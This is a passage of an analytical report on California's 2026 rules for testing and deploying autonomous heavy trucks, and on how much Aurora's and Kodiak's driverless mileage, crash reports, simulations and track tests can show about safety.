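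The wording is also unclear about permits. The first stage calls for miles driven "with a valid Drivered Testing Permit", but a California permit has no force in Texas. The most natural reading is that the Texas truck needed a safety driver doing the same job. Under a stricter reading, only miles the company drove after getting its California permit would count.

Aurora's miles with an observer aboard don't seem to meet the requirement for the first stage, because the observer was not responsible for supervising the truck, whereas a California test driver must be.

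The first stage is meant partly to produce a record of the times a safety driver had to take over because something failed. An observer who isn't supposed to take over can't produce that record, even though a truck that drives safely with nobody supervising it has passed a harder test than one with an alert safety driver.

Observer miles are much more likely to count toward the second stage, which requires 500,000 miles under a permit that doesn't call for a safety driver. Aurora logged roughly 420,000 driverless miles in the 12 months to the end of June 2026, slightly more than the out-of-state maximum. The DMV might reasonably ask what the observers were told to do and whether any touched the controls.

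The rules don't mention observers, so the department will have to decide how to treat them. The definition of "testing" may also cause difficulty. It covers driving done to assess, demonstrate or validate the system, and Aurora's Texas trucks were also running a commercial service, although a company can validate its system while hauling freight.

To claim any of these miles, a company must give California its crash reports and its data on system failures and hard braking from the other state. If Aurora or Kodiak claims Texas miles, California will receive safety data that Texas's own licensing agency doesn't require.

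### Removing the safety driver

A company applying for driverless testing must certify that its trucks meet the definition of Level 4 or 5 and can operate without anyone in the driver's seat. It must explain how a truck reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it makes a controlled stop if a failure prevents that. It must also keep its first permit so it can go back to testing with a safety driver.

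The California DMV tells the company within 10 business days whether its application is complete. It then reviews the contents, with no fixed deadline, and may bring in outside experts to examine the safety case. In Texas, by contrast, TxDMV must approve any complete application.

Much of the application concerns people outside the truck. The company must monitor each truck continuously over a communications network with a backup and explain what the truck will do if the connection fails. Emergency officials must be able to reach someone within 30 seconds who knows the truck's situation. The company's plan for first responders must also explain how the truck will pull into an inspection site and follow an inspector's directions.

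Remote drivers must meet nearly the same standards as test drivers, including limits on violations, working-hours rules and drug testing. Those who drive heavy trucks must also meet federal knowledge and skill standards for commercial drivers. Remote assistants need company training, but the state doesn't check their driving records.

Both must be able to stop the truck in its current path and keep it there. This is useful when a firefighter needs the truck to stay still, but stopping in an interstate lane is also dangerous. The rules don't limit how many trucks each remote assistant handles. The company only has to explain how it decides how many people it needs on duty.

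One emergency requirement seems to leave out heavy trucks. Local officials can order autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an emergency area, and companies must pass on the order within two minutes. The department announced this requirement for autonomous vehicle companies generally, but the relevant certification in the testing rules applies only to vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds.

### Where the trucks can go

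Without a safety driver, a heavy truck must stay on routes that are legal for its size and weight. It can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations. These restrictions don't apply while a safety driver is aboard, so a company can test on a wider range of streets than it can later use without one.

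Detours are one decision that a driver normally makes without much thought. When a road closes, remote staff can't rely only on an ordinary mapping app to choose another route, because the app may send the truck under a low bridge or onto a road with a weight limit. If the official detour is illegal for that truck, the company must make sure the truck can park legally, and must check the route before the truck continues. The truck may take an alternative route for safety, but not just to deliver on time.

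At every stage, the rules bar autonomous trucks from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement, or hazardous materials that require warning placards. Household movers can't use them either. Customers, outside safety reviewers and company staff may ride along for tests and demonstrations.

### Paid freight and deployment

Test trucks can probably carry freight for pay. The testing rules prohibit charging passengers but contain no similar ban for cargo, and California dropped its old restriction on paid deliveries while drafting them. The definition of deployment includes "transporting property for a fee", but it ends with the words "outside of a testing program", which seem to leave room for paid loads during testing.

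This makes the mileage requirement much easier to bear. At $2 a mile, roughly what Aurora aims to charge in Texas, 500,000 miles would bring in $1 million if the trucks were always loaded. The company would still have to pay its safety drivers during the first stage, but it could serve customers while it built up miles.

The third permit, for deployment, still matters because it lets a company offer its trucks commercially outside a testing program. The company could sell or lease them to freight companies, as Aurora plans to do, instead of running every truck with its own staff. A deployment permit also has no end date, while testing permits expire after two years unless renewed.

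To deploy its trucks, a company must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that they are safe. DMV must then be satisfied that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash, injury or death. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this phrase. DMV therefore has a lot of discretion and could refuse a company that has completed its million miles.

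The application must also describe how the truck will stop if the system fails, including how it will move a safe distance from traffic "to the extent practicable". That wording is flexible, but a company whose truck could only stop in its lane would have to explain why. Texas doesn't specify where a truck must stop.

### Changes that require more testing

A driverless testing permit covers particular trucks, roads and conditions. A company must drive another 250,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to:

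- use a different make or model of truck;
- operate in a new area or on a new type of road;
- change its days or hours of operation;
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph;
- remove or change a restriction, such as a ban on driving in rain; or
- change the level of automation.

Up to 200,000 of these miles can come from other states, and at least 50,000 must be in California. The 10-truck fleet would need 12 or 13 days to drive the California minimum, or about 63 days to drive the full distance.

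Texas did not require Aurora to drive a set number of miles when it switched from Peterbilt to International trucks. If Aurora made the same switch in California during driverless testing, it would first have to run the new model with safety drivers.

The same requirement is harder to justify for small changes. On its face, a company that wanted to start an hour earlier would need as many miles as one that wanted to change trucks. That gives companies a strong incentive to ask for broad hours and large areas in their first application.

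Software is the biggest gap. A company must give DMV the software version when it identifies its test vehicles, but a new version isn't on the list of changes that require more miles, even though a major update could alter the truck's behavior far more than a new starting time. DMV would see the revised safety case when the company renewed its permit or applied for a change, or if DMV asked for information.

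After deployment, similar changes still require 250,000 miles, but the company can drive them with or without a safety driver, as long as at least 50,000 are driverless miles in California.

If the department finds a problem that doesn't justify suspending the permit, it can also require the company to put a test driver or support staff aboard, reduce the size of its fleet, or limit where and when the trucks run. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone could be severely injured before an investigation is finished. Otherwise it gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, or 30 days' notice for a deployment permit. In Texas, a company can usually keep its authorization while it tries to fix the problem.

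### What the companies must report

Companies must send California the crash reports they file with NHTSA and, each month, their mileage, hard-braking events and certain system failures. Companies testing without a driver must also report each time a truck gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The monthly requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was August 26, 2026 if the rules took effect the day they were approved.

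The system-failure reports replace California's old disengagement reports, which counted every time a test driver or the system switched off autonomous mode. Companies now report only the times a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They can't leave out a failure just because a simulation suggests nothing bad would have happened.

The California DMV agreed with the industry that the old reports included too many routine or precautionary takeovers to be useful. A cautious company could look worse than a careless one because its drivers took over sooner. But the new measure depends on what the company considers a malfunction. If a safety driver brakes because the software has misjudged a pedestrian, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though safety drivers are there to catch such errors.

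The hard-braking reports may also miss important events because some loaded trucks may not brake hard enough to trigger one. A company must report when the system slows a vehicle by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared (about 11 mph per second) for half a second. A loaded tractor that just meets the federal braking standard slows by an average of about 10.6 mph per second.

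A loaded truck could therefore make something close to an emergency stop without triggering a report. Some of these stops will still be reported, because many trucks can brake harder than the standard requires and braking can peak above its average. But the threshold seems better suited to cars, and a lower one for heavy trucks would give the department more information.

Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine under the testing rules, but it gives the department a reason to investigate and, if necessary, restrict the company's permit.

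### What the industry objected to

Aurora and Kodiak welcomed the final rules. Aurora said it was "encouraged to see a regulatory path being established", according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that Kodiak said the rules made the requirements clear while maintaining oversight.

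By then the department had accepted many of the industry's requests. Manufacturers, technology companies, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies took part in a public hearing in San Francisco on June 10, 2025, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

| Earlier proposal | Objection | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send DMV a revised safety case within 10 business days of a material change | "Material" was unclear, and proving every change would be a burden | Describe the safety case when applying, or when DMV asks |
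| List every route for driverless trucks | The list would be hard to maintain as a fleet grew | No route list in the permit rules' road limits |
| Issue a state permit to each remote assistant | Assistants don't drive the truck | Company training and a valid driver's license |
| Report disengagements | Most were routine | Report certain system failures |

The route concession is limited, because DMV will still get much of the same information. A company must notify local authorities of every public road in their area that its driverless trucks will use, and send DMV a copy of that notice.

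Dropping the safety-case updates is the most worrying change, since the department expects companies to keep refining their safety cases. A company that discovers a serious flaw in its argument should tell the department before its next application. A narrower rule could have required prompt notice only when a safety claim turned out to be false.

Companies were also uneasy about the lack of a single standard for safety cases. The department replied that automated driving has no single standard, so each company should explain which standards and methods it used. This is fair to companies with different designs, but it makes their safety cases harder to compare. The department also responded to comments about its use of outside experts, saying that state law encourages it to consult specialists and that contracts would require them to protect trade secrets.

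The industry failed to get the mileage requirement removed, but the department clarified how out-of-state miles could count. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a company needs safety data equivalent to California's to use them. The allowance greatly reduces costs for companies already testing in Texas or Arizona. It helps a new company based in California much less, because that company would have to drive all 500,000 miles in the state or set up operations in another.

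A weakness of any fixed mileage requirement is that easy miles on an empty highway count as much as difficult ones. California partly addresses this by requiring tests throughout the conditions in which a company plans to operate. The 500,000-mile minimum also ensures that every company supervises its trucks for a substantial distance, however confident it is in them, but it may not be enough to show that a truck is safe.

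### The first permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

Aurora and Kodiak received the first heavy-truck testing permits in August 2026, about three and a half months after the state approved the rules. Popa reported that testing was already under way. Aurora was using safety drivers in California while its new International trucks ran in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat.

If a company had started with 10 trucks on September 1 and driven each one 400 miles a day, it would have completed 100,000 California miles on September 25. Without any miles from other states, it would reach 500,000 on January 3, 2027. It would then have to wait for the DMV to review its application before removing the driver.

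The Teamsters, who had promised to fight the rules in court, sued in August as well. The rules lifted the ban on heavy autonomous trucks, so if a court threw them out, the old weight limit would presumably return and people would have to drive the trucks. If the court struck down only the later stages, companies could keep testing with a safety driver but could not remove the driver. This would be close to what the union had sought through the bills that Newsom vetoed.

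The 2012 statute set no weight limit, which would be an obstacle to any argument that the department had no power to admit heavy trucks. A challenge to the department's procedure could be more promising if it had made a serious mistake. Before adopting the rules, the department corrected one possible mistake by restoring a sentence about the minimum California mileage, which it had removed as redundant without giving the public proper notice.

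## What the driverless miles show about safety

By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles that the company counts as driverless, without a collision that it attributed to its system. Nearly all of those miles had an observer aboard. The total is also far too small to show whether the trucks kill fewer people than human-driven trucks do.

### How far the trucks have driven

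| Operator | Roads | Driverless total | People aboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Highways in Texas and the Southwest | Nearly 440,000 miles by June 2026 | An observer on about 99% of the miles |
| Kodiak, for Atlas | Private roads in the Permian Basin | About 58,000 paid hours by September 2026 | Nobody |
| Kodiak, highway trucks | Interstates | None by early December 2026 | Safety driver or "safety observer" |
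| TuSimple | Arizona roads | More than 80 miles on the first run, then hundreds more | Nobody, but escorts followed the first run |
| Starsky | Florida's Turnpike | 9.4 miles | Nobody, but escorts drove alongside |

The 99% estimate excludes only the roughly 6,000 miles Aurora drove before the observer moved to the driver's seat. An observer rode in the back on some of those trips, so Aurora drove even fewer miles with nobody aboard.

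The observer may not always have been able to reach the controls. Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025) reported that the observer on that 600-mile route would be "far back from the wheel". This could mean a driver's seat pushed well back or a place in the rear of the cab. If the observer sat in the rear, a good share of the miles since October 2025 were closer to empty-cab driving than Aurora's agreement with PACCAR suggests.

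Aurora's driverless total passed 100,000 miles in early October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026. The next 190,000 miles took more than five months. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) explains that the company had 10 driverless trucks in December, then cut the number to free trucks for validating new routes and to prepare for its new model.

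According to the same letter, bad weather constrained driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. So most of the first 250,000 miles were probably driven in good weather, while figures for human truck drivers include driving in rain and fog.

Kodiak counts its driverless work in hours. Kodiak AI (2025) reported just over 5,200 paid hours by the end of September 2025, and the total grew about elevenfold over the next year, to about 58,000. Kodiak's first delivery for Atlas averaged 10 mph. At that speed, 58,000 hours would be 580,000 miles, more than Aurora's total, but the hours may include time spent waiting to load. The trucks also drove on slow private roads, so it would make little sense to add their work to Aurora's highway miles.

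Developers often quote a much larger number for "autonomous" or "commercial" miles, which includes miles driven with a safety driver. Aurora had driven more than 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January 2026, and about 6% of them were driverless. Quartr's *Kodiak AI (KDK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists 3 million autonomous miles for Kodiak. The company's 5,200 driverless hours at that point would have contributed only about 50,000 miles.

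### Collisions that Aurora doesn't count

Aurora's letters to shareholders describe a "perfect driverless safety record with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", and its July results use the same wording about collisions (Aurora, 2026). This means that Aurora blamed its system for no collisions. The trucks may have had others, but the February letter gives no count of them.

A February 2026 crash in Dallas illustrates the difference. A robotaxi run by another developer, Avride, entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a pickup that had run the red, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14065* (2026). A post in Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions* series praises an Aurora truck for anticipating that another vehicle was about to run a red light. If avoiding such crashes is part of good driving, failing to avoid one should count somewhat against the robotaxi, even though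 most people would blame the pickup's driver.

A truck can also help cause a crash without being legally at fault. If it brakes hard for a shadow and a car runs into the trailer, the police will probably blame the car's driver for following too closely. TuSimple first blamed the Tucson crash on human error, and on that account it might not have counted as "attributed" either.

The usual figures for human truckers include crashes regardless of fault, but Aurora's count of zero leaves out collisions it blames on other people, so the two aren't directly comparable. Aurora could fix this by publishing every collision.

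### What the federal crash reports add

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The Avride report gives the vehicle, the city, the month, the speed and whether the system was engaged, followed by the company's narrative. The published version omits the day and street names.

Two crashes are described in enough detail to be useful here, the first in a federal report and the second in Aurora's own account.

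| Crash | Person aboard | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TuSimple, Interstate 10 in Tucson, April 2022 | Safety driver and test engineer | The truck obeyed an old steering command and hit a concrete barrier |
| Aurora, between Fort Worth and El Paso, undated | Safety driver | Another vehicle veered into the left side of the trailer |

Both trucks had safety drivers aboard, but that doesn't show that driverless trucks are safer, because safety drivers were aboard for nearly all of the industry's highway miles. NHTSA collects crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. A company with 10 reports may be more dangerous than one with two, or it may have driven 10 times as far.

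### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a truck has serious crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a record with no serious crashes would be unlikely at any rate above 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* miles with no serious crashes.

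For Aurora's 440,000 miles, the bound is 3 ÷ 0.44, or about 6.8 events per million miles. The record is consistent with a truck that never causes a collision and with a truck that causes one every 147,000 miles.

Heavy trucks in the US are involved in about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Aurora (2026) told a California state commission that large-truck crashes killed 5,900 people in 2022. Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, so that is about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. This supports the 1.6 figure, since deaths should be somewhat higher than fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person.

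The table applies the calculation to fatal crashes. Aurora has announced none.

| Miles with no fatal crash | 95% upper bound on the rate | Compared with the national truck rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 (Aurora before the observer moved) | One per 2,000 miles | About 31,000 times as high |
| 440,000 (Aurora by June 2026) | One per 147,000 miles | About 430 times |
| 500,000 (one stage of California's testing) | One per 167,000 miles | 375 times |
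| 1,000,000 (both stages) | One per 333,000 miles | About 190 times |
| 187.5 million | One per 62.5 million miles | The same |

A developer would need nearly 190 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its trucks have fewer fatal crashes per mile than ordinary ones. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same kind of calculation to get 275 million miles for cars.

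Even a truck with half the national fatal crash rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 187.5 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. A single fatal crash, even one caused by a drunk driver crossing the median, would raise the required distance to about 296 million miles. The national rate also covers city streets and two-lane roads. If interstates are safer than those roads, as seems likely, Aurora's fair benchmark is a lower rate, and showing that its trucks beat it would take even more miles.

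Ordinary crashes are much more common. Police record about half a million large trucks in crashes each year, roughly 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, average human truckers would have about a 52% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a police-recorded crash, regardless of fault. Aurora's perfect record is about what one would expect from one careful long-haul driver over four years. This is reassuring, but Aurora needs better evidence to support the word "superhuman", which it uses in its letters.

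The calculation also assumes that the truck stays the same. Aurora has changed its software repeatedly since April 2025, and in July 2026 it began using a different tractor with new sensors and computers. Nearly all of the 440,000 miles came from the older Peterbilts. Much of what the company learned will carry over, but the trucks that now run with an empty driver's seat started with almost no driverless record.

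### What California's 500,000 miles can catch

California's mileage requirement cannot show that a truck is safe enough to run alone. A truck with 10 times the national rate of fatal crashes would have a 92% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, and a truck with 100 times that rate would still have a 45% chance.

The requirement is much better at exposing frequent faults. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles on average, it has less than a 1% chance of making none in 500,000 miles. The developer would almost certainly discover the problem while a safety driver was still aboard, provided someone recognized the mistake and recorded it.

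The rule is therefore a reasonable first filter. Raising it to 190 million miles would be impractical, because the 10-truck fleet in the earlier example, covering 4,000 miles a day, would need about 130 years to drive that far. The state has to rely mainly on the safety case for evidence about rarer failures.

### Why supervised miles are hard to read

When a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody can observe what the system would have done next, so some evidence about its safety is lost even when the driver is right to intervene.

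In Aurora's crash between Fort Worth and El Paso, the system detected a vehicle coming toward the truck and planned to move onto the shoulder, according to Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe*. The other vehicle kept coming at over 65 mph and hit the trailer. Aurora's *Stories from the road* says the system recognized the collision within milliseconds, and the safety driver then took control, slowed down and pulled over. Taking over was probably the right decision, but it meant that the software's ability to bring the damaged truck to a safe stop had to be tested in a simulator instead of on the road.

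To reconstruct an event like this, engineers start from the sensor recordings and simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. They have to guess how the other vehicle would have behaved and how the damaged trailer would have handled. Small errors matter because crashes are rare. Suppose safety drivers take over 200 times in a million miles, and the simulation shows that two of those events would have ended in a crash. If it missed crashes in two of the other 198, the true crash rate is twice the company's estimate.

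Runs without any takeover avoid this difficulty, but many are needed. If Kodiak had completed 100 consecutive trips to Houston without intervention, each about 240 miles long, the 3/*n* bound would still allow a rate as high as one necessary takeover every 8,000 miles.

Observer miles should be easier to interpret because the observer isn't supposed to intervene. Aurora could settle the remaining doubt by saying how often an observer has touched the controls. If none ever has, the observer's presence makes little difference to what the miles show about the software.

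Supervised driving exposes gaps in the requirements and gives engineers a large record of ordinary driving in which nobody intervened. But its crash rate reflects the combined performance of the truck and the safety driver.

### Simulation and replayed crashes

No developer can wait for 190 million miles before removing the driver, so each relies largely on other tests to show that its trucks are safe. Aurora's Virtual Testing Suite simulates millions of scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage on a road, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. Engineers can make a simulated car cut in front of the truck thousands of times, varying its speed and distance slightly each time.

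A large number of simulated scenarios may still represent the road poorly. Simulating a million versions of a vehicle cutting in front of a truck doesn't test how the truck would respond to a mattress falling from a pickup. Simulated sensor data may also be cleaner than real data, as it was in Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

Developers can check some simulated behavior against real events. In one example from Aurora, a large truck began merging too early, and the Aurora truck moved over within its lane to make room, as it had in similar simulations. This shows that the behavior can carry over to the road. But Aurora chose the example and did not compare it with how often a truck responded badly.

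A stricter kind of simulation replays real fatal crashes, so Aurora can't invent easy ones. Another post in its *Preventing fatal collisions* series covers 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California, between 2018 and 2022. Engineers recreated each crash with the Aurora Driver in place of different vehicles, sometimes the one that started the collision and sometimes one that had to react. But the sample is small, and even a perfect score on 14 independent crashes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%.

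The strongest published study of this type concerns cars. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), working for Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with a Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. The Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started it. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which it could do little to prevent.

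The results are impressive, but replays of human crashes are biased in the system's favor. They include only situations in which a human driver failed, so they can show which crashes the software would prevent but not which new ones it would cause. TuSimple's truck, for example, steered into a barrier because it executed an outdated command. No human trucker would have done that, so a collection of human crashes would never have tested for it.

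### Staged failures on a test track

Track tests are the best way to study hardware failures because engineers can cut power to a steering motor at 65 mph and measure how far the truck drifts before the backup takes over. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Aurora demonstrated its fault management system during development, along with an update for driving between its terminals.

A few hundred of these tests can replace many millions of miles of driving. Suppose the main steering fails once every 10,000 hours, or every 650,000 miles at highway speed. If the backup works in all 300 of 300 staged failures, its failure rate is no more than 1% by the 3/*n* bound. The truck would then lose all steering at most about once every 65 million miles. Observing 300 natural failures of the main steering would take 195 million miles of driving.

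The result depends on the staged failures resembling real ones. A cleanly cut wire is easier to handle than a corroded connector that works on and off, and a truck is easier to control on a dry track than on a wet bridge. The result depends just as much on the estimate of how often the main system fails, and a company with a few dozen trucks may not know that rate very well. An outside reviewer would therefore want to see how the engineers chose the faults as well as how many tests the truck passed.

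### Crash comparisons and the robotaxi record

The remaining approach is to compare ordinary crashes, which happen often enough to count. Robotaxis are the best example because they have driven much farther than trucks. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, Waymo would have passed Aurora's 14-month mileage in nine days even if each ride had been only a mile long.

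Kusano and colleagues (2025), also working for Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel to human crash rates in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it is far more convincing than a count of only the crashes blamed on the cars. Its main weaknesses are that Waymo's own researchers did the work and that they had to adjust the human figures for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

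These results make it more believable that software can drive a truck safely, but they don't show that Aurora's or Kodiak's software does. Waymo's system is a different product, and the study covered city streets, where Waymo's biggest gain came at intersections, which interstates don't have. The main dangers for a highway truck include a stopped vehicle far ahead, a car cutting in at speed and a tire failure under a heavy load. A robotaxi at 30 mph can usually respond to trouble by stopping, which is much harder for a loaded truck at 65 mph. Robotaxi miles on freeways would be better evidence about the software, but they wouldn't show how well a truck brakes or how stable it is in a crosswind.

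Truck developers could make a similar comparison fairly soon. If Aurora's trucks had half the national rate of police-recorded crashes, they would average six in 8 million miles, compared with 12 for ordinary trucks. A fleet with the ordinary rate would have about a 5% chance of having six or fewer. Aurora's revenue plans imply that 200 trucks would drive about 40 million miles a year, so they could cover 8 million in around 10 weeks. The same fleet would need nearly five years to drive 190 million.

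A lower rate of ordinary crashes would be good evidence of safety, but it might not mean fewer deaths per mile. A truck could avoid almost every scrape in a loading yard and still have a rare fault that sends it across a median. A fair comparison would also have to match roads and weather, and use human drivers on the same interstates where possible.
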